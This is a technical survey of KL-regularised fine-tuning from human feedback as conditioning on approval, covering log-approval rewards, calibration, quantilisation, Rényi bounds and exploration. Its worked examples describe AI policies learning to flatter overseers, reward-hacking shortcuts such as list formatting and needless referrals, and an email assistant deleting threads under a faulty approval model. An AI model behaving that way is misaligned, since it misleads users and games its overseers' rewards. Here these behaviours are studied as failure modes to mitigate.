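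Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the default during training from human feedback. The formula for the reward gain partly explains this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that if rewards under the default are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is exactly σ × √(2 × KL). But real rewards usually aren't normally distributed, and the formula describes exact solutions, not policies partway through training.

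### Should a policy concentrate on the best action?

Other researchers have objected that collapse is often desirable. A decision-maker should take the action that looks best given its beliefs, and choosing at random has no value in itself. If variety matters, the reward should account for it. For example, someone who wants a second attempt at a problem can reward solutions that work given that the earlier ones failed, so near-copies of a failed attempt score badly. On this view, staying near the default is a practical measure that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

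Korbak and colleagues accept part of this, noting that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output. But they add that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. Methods that use the whole distribution can do better, for instance by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer.

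The stronger reply is that nobody has a perfect reward. If the email assistant's approval estimates held in all circumstances, its best policy would be to always ask. But they may not hold, and the default policy contains information about good behaviour that the approval model lacks. Some systems are also built to predict text, and their developers may want exactly a conditioned version of the original distribution.

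Conditioning can still make behaviour worse, because faults in whatever it conditions on carry over to the policy. Suppose 70% of a default policy's replies are accurate and 30% are flattering but wrong, and that overseers approve of 60% of the accurate replies and 90% of the flattering ones. If the approval model predicts these rates perfectly, the posterior policy flatters 39% of the time, so it is less accurate than the default even though the inference is exact. A policy that only maximised approval would always flatter, and a KL penalty with a low β comes close to this, with 96% of replies flattering at β = 0.1.

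## Learning the probability of approval and choosing its scale

The email example used known approval probabilities, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from human judgements. Yes-or-no verdicts allow the developer to estimate these probabilities directly, while comparisons only show which of two outputs people prefer.

### Learning from verdicts

Suppose overseers label individual actions "approve" or "disapprove". A developer can train a classifier, a network that outputs a number q between 0 and 1, by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. The loss is −ln q when the overseer approves and −ln(1 − q) when the overseer doesn't. For an action with approval probability p, the average loss is

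−p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The average loss is smallest when q equals p. If overseers approve 80% of the time, an output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.500, compared with 0.526 for an output of 0.7 and 0.545 for 0.9. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the output approaches g.

A developer can learn the probability of approval from one vote per item. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to predict what share of raters would prefer one reply to another. With 50,000 votes each, a judge trained on one vote for each of 50,000 prompts came closer to the true shares than one trained on ten votes for each of 5,000 (a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097). But the two judges used different training methods, and the votes came from a language model playing different people.

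Classifiers usually compute an unrestricted score r and convert it to the approval probability g with the sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r). The score is then the logit, or log-odds, of approval, ln(g/(1 − g)). The log-approval reward is ln σ(r).

A 2023 proposal was to have people estimate the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property. The developer would then use the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. In theory, this tells the developer which event the policy conditions on, but training might still teach the model to produce outputs that only seem to have the property.

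### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which determines only the differences between scores. Each comparison is between replies to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any prediction.

The constant doesn't affect KL-regularised optimisation with raw rewards, because it cancels when the policy is normalised. It does matter if one applies ln σ to the scores. Suppose two replies to a prompt score 0 and 2. With β = 1, the log-approval reward multiplies the odds of the second reply against the first by σ(2)/σ(0), or 1.76. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change how well they fit the comparison data, but it reduces the factor to σ(7)/σ(5), or 1.006.

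Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by defining approval relative to a reference output. A reply counts as good if the overseer would prefer it to the reference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is

g = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference output's score. Any constant added to both scores now cancels. KL-regularised optimisation conditions on approval when the reward is ln g, so the matching reward is

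u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

This reward rises almost one for one with the score when the score is well below the reference, and levels off above it. Raising a reply's score from four points below the reference to three points below adds 0.97 to the reward, while raising it from three points above to four points above adds 0.03.

The reference therefore sets how strict the overseer is. If it is too low, nearly every reply counts as good, which leaves little for training to improve. If it is too high, ln σ is almost a straight line and the reward behaves like the raw score. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 replies per prompt from the default policy and trained a model to estimate the 85th percentile of the scores, so a reply at that percentile has an approval probability of one half.

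A score that is exceptional for one prompt may be ordinary for another, which is a good reason to set the reference separately for each prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons to score 100 default replies to each of ten prompts, and found that the relation between a reply's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gets the threshold from labellers by letting them reject every reply on offer. The model then learns how good a reply to each prompt must be for people to accept it.

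Pandey and colleagues instead assume that the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B is g(A)/(g(A) + g(B)), where g is the approval probability itself. This makes g proportional to the exponential of the score, so the posterior is the ordinary solution for the untransformed reward. But if people prefer A to B 99.9% of the time, A must be 999 times as likely to be approved, so B can be approved at most about 0.1% of the time. That seems implausible when B is a decent reply. Comparisons alone can't show which interpretation is right, but a modest number of yes-or-no verdicts could.

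### Probability versus odds

If r is the logit of the approval probability g, then e^r is the odds of approval, g/(1 − g). With β = 1, using r as the reward multiplies the default policy by the odds, whereas using ln g multiplies it by the probability. The two are nearly equal when approval is unlikely (a probability of 0.02 corresponds to odds of 0.0204) but differ greatly when it is likely.

Wang and colleagues give the example of two replies that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their odds are 99 and 999, so raw reward multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first, as set by the default, by about ten. Log-approval multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two replies, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

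The difference matters most when the model makes a mistake. Suppose β = 1 and the email assistant's approval model is correct about every action except deletion, which it wrongly gives a logit of 10 (an approval probability of 0.99995, or odds of about 22,000).

| Action | Log-approval, no error | Raw logit, no error | Log-approval, deletion at logit 10 | Raw logit, deletion at logit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
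| Draft a reply | 0.730 | 0.604 | 0.721 | 0.012 |
| Ask a question | 0.235 | 0.388 | 0.232 | 0.008 |
| Send at once | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.0002 |
| Delete the thread | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | 0.013 | 0.979 |

Under raw reward, the assistant deletes 98% of threads. Under log-approval it deletes about 1.3%, and it would delete the same share if the logit were 20 or 100, because a probability can't exceed 1. When there is no error, the assistant does somewhat better under raw reward, winning approval 83% of the time compared with 81% under log-approval, because raw reward moves it further from the default.

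This protection weakens as β falls. With log-approval and the same mistake, the assistant deletes 6.5% of threads at β = 0.1 and 24% at β = 0.05. Each approval probability is raised to the power 1/β, so lowering β shrinks drafting's 0.8 and asking's 0.9 far more than deletion's near-certain approval.

The odds are the right factor when exactly one action is acceptable, because evidence for one action is then also evidence against the others. The probability that action a is acceptable and the rest aren't is proportional to g(a) multiplied by 1 − g(b) for every other action b, which equals the odds g(a)/(1 − g(a)) times a constant. Replies to an email don't meet this condition, since a user might be happy with either a draft or a question.

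### Policy Shaping

Odds of this kind appear in one of the first uses of a product rule with human feedback. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, combined a person's "right" and "wrong" labels with what a reinforcement-learning system had found out for itself. They assumed that the person knows the best action but that each label reaches the system correctly only with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

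C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds, where each net "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). With C = 0.8, one net "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the probability stays at 0.5 regardless of how many there are.

Griffith and colleagues then assumed that only one action is optimal in each situation, which turns these probabilities into weights proportional to their odds. Their algorithm, Advise, multiplies those weights by the learner's estimate of the probability that each action is best. This estimate takes the place of the default policy and changes as the learner gains experience.

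The experiments compared Advise with three methods that convert each label into a numerical reward. They used small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, and a simulated teacher with adjustable accuracy. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise improved on unaided learning in Pac-Man by 77% of the maximum possible reward, compared with 58% for the best of the other methods. When only 55% of labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as a learner with no teacher, and the other three methods did worse. One of them beat Advise in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled half the moves with 80% accuracy.

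Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made it give little weight to the teacher's labels. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a bad policy, especially when labels are rare. Most settings of the rival methods had to be retuned for each game and each level of reliability, while C depends only on the teacher.

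### Testing the log-approval reward

Wang and colleagues tested their reward on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model (PaLM-2-XXS) that had been further trained on good example replies. They used Anthropic's collections of human comparisons, with about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model, a 220-million-parameter T5-base network, on half of each collection and took prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. They repeated the reinforcement learning with many values of β, using either the raw score or log-approval as the reward.

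Two other models judged the results: a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and a larger version of PaLM 2 prompted to choose the better reply. Both preferred the log-approval policies at every distance from the default. A log-approval policy produced fewer replies with very low or very high scores than a raw-reward policy at about the same KL divergence.

The researchers also counted how often policies took two shortcuts. Policies trained for helpfulness on raw scores tended to format answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness tended to tell users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much less common under log-approval. These counts are useful because they don't depend on the larger reward model, which might share some of the smaller one's biases.

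Neither half of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, because a constant for each prompt cancels. Applying ln σ without a reference did worse than the raw score. This amounts to using a reference score of zero for every prompt, and the zero point on a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary.

These experiments didn't test the ordinary Bayesian update. For helpfulness, the log-approval runs used β from about 0.02 to 0.14, which corresponds to approval by 7 to 49 independent overseers. Wang and colleagues explain that log-approval needs a weaker penalty to reach the same divergence, because the reward stops growing once replies are good.

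A later test was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, 2025) trained Google's Gemma2-2B model with several versions of the reward and β = 0.005, equivalent to 200 independent approvals. Under log-approval, the score kept rising while the policy's replies beat the default policy's less often. But on a separate benchmark that adjusts for length, the final log-approval policy beat the default 48% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the raw-reward policy.

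Fu and colleagues did better, at 71%, by using the probability σ(r − r_ref) as the reward instead of its logarithm. This reward lies between 0 and 1, whereas log-approval can be a large negative number. They argue that extreme rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training. They found a smaller benefit with an algorithm that has no critic. The two methods also used different reference scores, so the logarithm may not explain the whole gap. The policy that maximises their objective is proportional to π0 × e^(g/β), which isn't the Bayesian posterior.

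### Requiring approval on several counts

A developer who wants replies that are both helpful and harmless (a logical AND) can add the two log-approval rewards. If the two judgements are independent given the prompt and the reply, the probability of passing both is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the rewards.

Adding raw scores lets a high score on one property offset a low score on the other. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on each property. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. The product of the odds is 81 for both replies, so their summed raw scores are equal. Their probabilities of beating the reference on both properties are 0.81 and about 0.45, so log-approval favours the balanced reply by a factor of about 1.8.

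In the experiments with both goals, a reply counted as a success if it scored above the default policy's median on each goal. Summing the log-approvals produced more successes than the best weighted sum of raw scores, even for policies close to the default, where there was little overoptimisation to prevent. The AND effect therefore seems to help even apart from preventing overoptimisation.

Independence is a strong assumption, and comparisons collected separately for each property can't test it. If two approval probabilities are both 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the true probability of passing both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The possible error is smaller when the probabilities are high. In the example, the balanced reply passes both tests at least 80% of the time and the other reply passes both at most 45% of the time, whatever the dependence between the judgements.

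### What calibration the method needs

An approval model is calibrated if its predictions match the rates at which overseers approve. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual approval rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

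A low ECE isn't enough, because a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the average (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025). For the email assistant, that model would assign 0.767 to every action and leave the default policy unchanged. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for approval, 0 otherwise), penalises such a model for not distinguishing good actions from bad.

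A low ECE is not always necessary either, because only the ratios between approval probabilities affect the posterior. The proportional error in each estimate is what matters, especially for actions that overseers rarely approve of. Estimating deletion's approval at 0.04 instead of 0.02 doubles the number of deleted threads, while estimating an action's approval at 0.98 instead of 0.96 changes its weight by only 2%. With raw logits, the second error matters too, because it roughly doubles the odds.

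A model can also look well calibrated while overestimating approval of a rare action. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to both drafts and deletions. Users would approve of 79% of these actions, close to the predicted 80%, because nearly all of them are drafts. But the assistant would delete about one thread in 100, compared with one in 3,800 if the estimate for deletion were correct. A developer would have to check the serious actions separately, which may mean collecting extra examples of them.

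The model must also stay accurate on the new policy's replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends collecting comparisons that cover the replies the policy is likely to give after training, and monitoring calibration during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model during policy training, with more weight on existing comparisons whose replies resemble the current policy's.

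### How well calibrated are reward models?

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four replies. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small error can ruin an otherwise good answer.

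Training and adjustment can greatly reduce calibration error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for an ordinary language model acting as judge, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions trained to give probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) reports less than 3% after fitting Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction, to half of the test data. However, that figure is for predicting which of two replies is better. A model can be well calibrated on such comparisons and still be poor at predicting whether either reply is acceptable.

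Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied the sigmoid directly to the scores of a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. This gave a probability of 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. Such a mismatch is expected if the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

They also measured calibration on the policy's outputs as it changed during training. Their judge estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used it to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 answers, its ECE was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge that used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions.

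Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. The model solved 72.2% of the problems in a standard test without training, 76.8% after training with the better-calibrated judge, and 75.5% after training with the other. The difference between the two judges is within the noise of a single run. The reward was the probability itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about log-approval.

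The better judge became overconfident on problems that the small model usually failed, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would not have changed a posterior, but the judge also gave more than a third of the correct answers a probability below one half. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

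## How near the default the posterior stays, and how it explores

Even a carefully calibrated approval model will make some mistakes, so it matters how far a mistake can move the policy. For a single decision, the approval rate Z limits how much more likely any action can become and how large the KL divergence from the default can be.

### Two limits for a single decision

The posterior policy multiplies each action's default probability by g/Z. An approval probability can't exceed 1, so

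π(a|s) / π0(a|s) = g(s,a) / Z(s) ≤ 1 / Z(s)

Summing over several actions gives the same limit for the whole set. For the email assistant, Z is 0.7672, so no action or set of actions can become more than 1.30 times as likely as it was under the default policy.

The user approves of 7,672 out of 10,000 actions from the default policy. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 contain a mistake that the user can't see. In the worst case, the user approves of all 50, so they make up 0.65% of the approved actions, compared with 0.5% of all actions.

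The KL divergence is the average of ln(g/Z) over the posterior's actions, so

KL(π ‖ π0) = ln(1/Z) + average of ln g under π ≤ ln(1/Z)

because ln g is never above zero. For the email assistant the limit is 0.265 nats and the average of ln g is −0.231, which leaves an actual divergence of 0.034 nats. The divergence reaches the limit only if the posterior takes nothing but actions with an approval probability of 1. That happens with the user who approves of every draft and question and of nothing else. Z is then 0.90, and the divergence is exactly ln(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats.

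Neither proof requires g to be accurate. Its values must lie between 0 and 1, and Z must be the average of those values, not overseers' actual approval rate. The first limit also applies to any measure of harm that is never negative. If the default policy causes £2 of damage per email on average, the posterior policy causes at most £2.61 on average, even if g does not reflect the damage at all.

The protection works in only one direction, because the posterior can make an action arbitrarily rare. If the approval model wrongly gave questions a near-zero probability of approval, the assistant would stop asking them.

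### The limit on ratios is the stronger one

A KL limit alone would allow much larger changes. A policy within 0.265 nats of the default could delete 14.6% of threads, compared with the default's 1%, if the other actions kept their proportions. The limit on ratios allows at most 1.3%.

The two limits belong to one family of measures, the Rényi divergences. For any order α above zero other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

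D_α(π ‖ π0) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ π(a|s)^α × π0(a|s)^(1−α)

Raising the order α gives more weight to the actions whose probability has grown most. At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio π/π0, as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains. The KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, as *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) also reviews, so an upper bound at infinite order applies to the KL divergence too. For the email assistant, the KL divergence is 0.034 nats, the infinite-order divergence is ln 1.17, or 0.160 nats, and the upper bound on both is 0.265 nats.

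### When approval is rare

Both limits weaken as the approval rate Z falls. At a rate of 10%, an action can become ten times as likely and the divergence can reach 2.3 nats. At one in a million, an action can become a million times as likely and the divergence can reach 13.8 nats. The posterior consists entirely of approved actions, and when the overseer rejects nearly everything the default policy does, those few actions may be quite unlike the policy's usual behaviour.

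Z can be low even when the posterior is close to the default. Halving every approval probability, as with the stricter user, leaves the posterior unchanged but raises the limits to 2.61 times and 0.958 nats. Dividing every g by the highest g removes this slack. In the email assistant example, the highest g is 0.9 for the original user and 0.45 for the stricter one, and after the division the limits are 1.17 times and 0.160 nats for both. A language model has too many possible replies to search for the highest approval probability, so the only safe upper bound on it is 1.

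Sometimes a low approval rate is unavoidable because the default policy is bad at the task. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. If it learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, it will usually fail. Suppose the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the overseer approves only correct solutions. The posterior policy then solves every puzzle, but an action can be up to 10,000 times as likely as under the default. If the imitation sometimes reaches a correct grid by a strange route, that route could account for most of the posterior's solutions. To make no action more than 10 times as likely, the system would have to fail at least 99.9% of the time.

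### Quantilisation

A developer can also choose the limit on ratios in advance by using quantilisation, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantiliser ranks the default policy's actions by a score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the default's proportions within it. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best 10% of what the default would do. Each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the default. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantiliser therefore has at most ten times the default's expected cost.

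Setting q to 0.7672 gives a quantiliser with the same 1.30 limit as the email assistant's posterior.

| Action | Default | Posterior | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 0.70 | 0.730 | 0.739 |
| Ask a question | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.261 |
| Send at once | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Delete the thread | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 0.767 | 0.806 | 0.826 |

The quantiliser wins more approval because it makes full use of the limit. It multiplies the best action's probability by 1.30, gives the next best as much of the remaining probability as the limit allows, and drops the rest. Taylor proved that no other policy with the same limit can have a higher expected score. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the infinite-order Rényi divergence also makes a quantiliser the best policy.

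If the approval model wrongly ranked deletion first, both methods would delete about 1.3% of threads. They are identical when every approval probability is 0 or 1 and q equals Z, since both then keep the approved actions and discard the others. In other cases, the quantiliser uses only the ranking, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether it keeps an action. With q = 0.2, the assistant would always ask a question, even though the user likes drafts nearly as much. The posterior accounts for the size of the difference, but its limit varies between emails. A developer who wants a fixed limit has to check Z and return to the default when Z is too low.

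Carey (2019) examined when the guarantee holds in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose the score never underestimates an action's true value and overestimates it by at most k on average under the default policy. The average overestimate under the quantiliser is then at most k/q. At q = 0.1, an average overestimate of half a point could therefore become as much as five points.

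The guarantee fails if the score can also underestimate by an arbitrarily large amount. Large hidden harms and large hidden benefits might cancel out in the default's average, and the quantiliser might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. The posterior policy has the same weakness, because the 1/Z limit applies only to harms, and the policy can lose the benefits that offset them under the default.

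Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning system learned to make it lean until it fell over. The quantilisers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they did better than the reward-maximising systems on all three tasks. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better on the hopping task than a system that imitated every demonstration, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than such a system on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated the exact quantiliser, which may account for some of the gap.

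### How repetition removes the protection

The limits apply to one update from one default policy. A developer might train a model to match the posterior, treat the result as the new default, and apply the same approval model again. After k rounds the policy is

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) × g(s,a)^k

This is the KL-regularised solution with β = 1/k, so ten updates have the same effect as lowering β to 0.1. Suppose again that the approval model is wrong only about deletion, but now assigns it an approval probability of 1.

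| Updates | Draft | Ask | Delete | Limit relative to the original default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.721 | 0.232 | 0.013 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.485 | 0.450 | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.190 | 0.574 | 0.236 | 23.6 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.906 | 90.6 |

No single update makes deletion more than 1.29 times as likely, and the fiftieth makes it only about 1% more likely. But the limits on the individual updates multiply, so the overall limit is 1 divided by the product of the approval rates in all the rounds. Deletion reaches the limit in every round because its approval probability is 1.

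The approval model predicts improvement throughout. Its predicted approval rate rises from 78% for the original default to 99% after fifty updates, while the true rate falls to about 10%. The early rounds are especially misleading because the assistant does improve at first, as it stops sending replies without checking.

Raising g to the fiftieth power would make sense if fifty independent overseers had to approve. Here, the same model's estimate is used fifty times, so its error is compounded fifty times. Fresh human judgements between rounds could correct the error, since after ten updates about 65 in every 1,000 actions would be deletions, and the overseers would reject nearly all of them. The developer can also measure every update against the original default, and can multiply the approval rates together as training proceeds and stop when the overall limit becomes too loose.

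Repeated decisions cause a similar problem even with a fixed default, because the limits for separate steps multiply when the steps form a sequence.

### Random exploration

A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated approval gets no feedback on the others, so it can't correct an estimate that is too low. The posterior policy still tries the other actions, each in proportion to its default probability times its approval probability. The email assistant still replies immediately to about one email in 28, so the user's feedback can regularly correct the estimate of 0.3 if it is too low.

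This exploration doesn't favour actions that would provide more information. Suppose the assistant could also archive a thread or forward it, that the default policy does each 5% of the time, and that both have an estimated approval probability of 0.5. The estimate for archiving comes from 10,000 evenly split verdicts, while the estimate for forwarding is a guess based on no verdicts. The posterior policy takes both actions equally often, although another verdict on archiving would barely change its estimate.

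Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, trace this limitation to the objectives used in control as inference. They compare two goals for an agent with a desired distribution over its future observations. The first is to make its expected observations as probable as possible under that distribution, which favours futures concentrated on the most desired outcomes. The second is to match the whole distribution, which favours a wide range of future observations. Only the second goal contains a term for how much the agent expects to learn about hidden features of the world. Most control-as-inference methods approximate the first goal and add randomness over actions. Millidge and colleagues argue that random trials are too slow when there are many possible actions.

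### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the weakness with a simple problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1.

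If there are enough rounds, the agent should try the second action immediately. One trial shows which action is better, and at worst it earns 3 points less than the first action would have. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action. The best strategy has an average regret of 1.5 points, because the trial loses 3 points half the time and nothing otherwise.

Standard control as inference uses the expected reward, which is zero for the second action. With ten actions, a uniform prior and a temperature of 1, the agent tries the second action in 3.9% of rounds. At a temperature of 0.2, it does so less than once in 1,000 rounds. A lower temperature makes the agent pursue reward more strongly, but it then takes longer to discover the action that might give the most reward. Even at the best temperature, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

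Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this by choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one. In this problem, the agent picks one of the two possibilities at random and acts as if it were true. Half the time it assumes that the second action gives a reward of 2, tries it and learns whether it does. Otherwise it takes the first action and picks again in the next round. Its average regret is 2, however many actions there are.

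K-learning makes a smaller change to control as inference. It averages the exponentiated reward over the rewards the agent considers possible, instead of exponentiating the average reward. At a temperature of 1, the second action's weight becomes the average of e² and e⁻², or 3.76, instead of 1. With ten actions, the agent tries it 13% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 89% at 0.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues report an average regret of at most 2.2.

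This same arithmetic made the optimality-variable method prefer a gamble to a steady reward. That preference was a fault because the outcome was pure luck and the agent learned nothing by trying the action. K-learning applies the arithmetic to uncertainty that experience can remove, and the preference fades as the agent learns.

The order of averaging and raising to a power matters for approval too. Suppose a user either always or never approves of some new action, with equal probability, so that g is 0.5. At β = 0.1, the usual rule averages first and gives the action a weight of 0.5^10, or about 0.001, compared with 0.107 for an action that the user is known to approve of 80% of the time. Raising each possibility to the tenth power before averaging gives the new action a weight of 0.5, so the assistant would strongly favour it instead of almost never trying it.

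### Exploration over several steps

Random exploration does even worse when the agent must make several unusual choices in a row. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) uses a chain of states in which the agent can either move right for a small penalty or leave. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can only find out which by going there. An agent that chooses at random in each state would need about a million attempts to move right twenty times in a row.

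Better beliefs about each action don't solve this by themselves. At every state there is a 50% chance that moving right is best, so an agent that follows these probabilities separately at each state chooses at random. It can go halfway and then leave, which isn't sensible under any possibility. Thompson sampling avoids this by sticking with one possibility for the whole attempt, and it reaches the end in two attempts on average.

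Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore work with the probability that the best policy would visit a state and take a given action there. Under this definition, an agent that has already moved right must be acting on the possibility that the last state gives a reward of 1, so it should carry on. These probabilities are usually too hard to compute exactly, so their algorithm, VAPOR, approximates them by solving an optimisation problem that adjusts both the reward, to account for uncertainty, and the amount of randomness, separately for each state and action. In the chain problem, VAPOR reaches the end on the first attempt.

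*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) adds a second binary variable to the usual optimality variable to represent the agent's uncertainty. The reward becomes a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of uncertainty, and the weight on uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. Ma and Lee argue that this works better than adding a bonus to the estimated reward, which may be wrong early on. They prove that the algorithm's regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee.

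### Does the criticism apply to staying near a default?

O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that control as inference often performs very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. KL-regularised fine-tuning may be such a case. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has no special mechanism for exploring. In each round, it compares a reply from its current policy with one from the reference policy, updates its estimates of human preferences, and adopts the KL-regularised solution for those estimates. The paper proves that the learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas the corresponding lower bound in ordinary reinforcement learning grows with the square root.

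The learner gets the evidence it needs without deliberate exploration, again because the probability ratios are limited. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible solution keeps each reply's probability between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its default value, so any reply that matters to the solution keeps appearing in the samples.

This is compatible with the earlier criticism because the two results compare the agent with different policies. O'Donoghue and colleagues use one that always takes the best action, while Wu and colleagues use the best KL-regularised policy, which is itself random. Wu and colleagues' regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is weak at the low temperatures developers often use. The bound doesn't directly cover the log-approval reward, which has no lower limit. If every approval probability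 were at least 0.02, as in the email example, the reward would have a lower limit and the factor at β = 1 would be 50.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that such a learner can identify the best reply well before its full policy settles. The total regret from choosing the reply with the highest estimated reward stays below a fixed amount, however long learning continues. The proof assumes that the best reply always beats the others by some minimum margin, which may not hold when a model can phrase the same good answer in many ways. Both results keep the original default as the reference throughout. Even so, a good action that the default takes once in a million times will take a very long time to assess.

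A lack of curiosity can be an advantage in an assistant that is already acting for users. An information-seeking assistant might delete a few threads just to find out whether the user would mind. A developer can learn this more safely by asking overseers to judge proposed actions before the assistant carries them out.

### Letting uncertainty restore the default

Uncertainty can also be a reason to stay closer to the default. In robotics, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, multiply the action distribution of a cautious hand-written controller, which serves as the default, by that of a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The learned policy consists of ten separately trained networks. The more they disagree, the wider its distribution becomes, and the closer the product stays to the controller's distribution.

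Both distributions are Gaussian, so their product is too. Its mean is

μ = (μ_L × σ_C² + μ_C × σ_L²) / (σ_C² + σ_L²)

where L stands for the learned policy and C for the controller. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learned policy proposes 0.8. If the learned policy's standard deviation is 0.25, the combined mean is 0.68. If the networks disagree and it rises to 1, the mean falls to 0.32, close to the controller's choice.

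Scaling the learned policy's curve to a peak of 1 turns it into a kind of approval probability, so the 1/Z limit applies. With the confident policy, Z is 0.25, so an action can become at most about four times as likely as under the controller. With the uncertain policy, Z is 0.77, so an action can become at most 1.29 times as likely. An uncertain policy leaves the default nearly unchanged because it gives a wide range of actions almost equal probabilities of approval.

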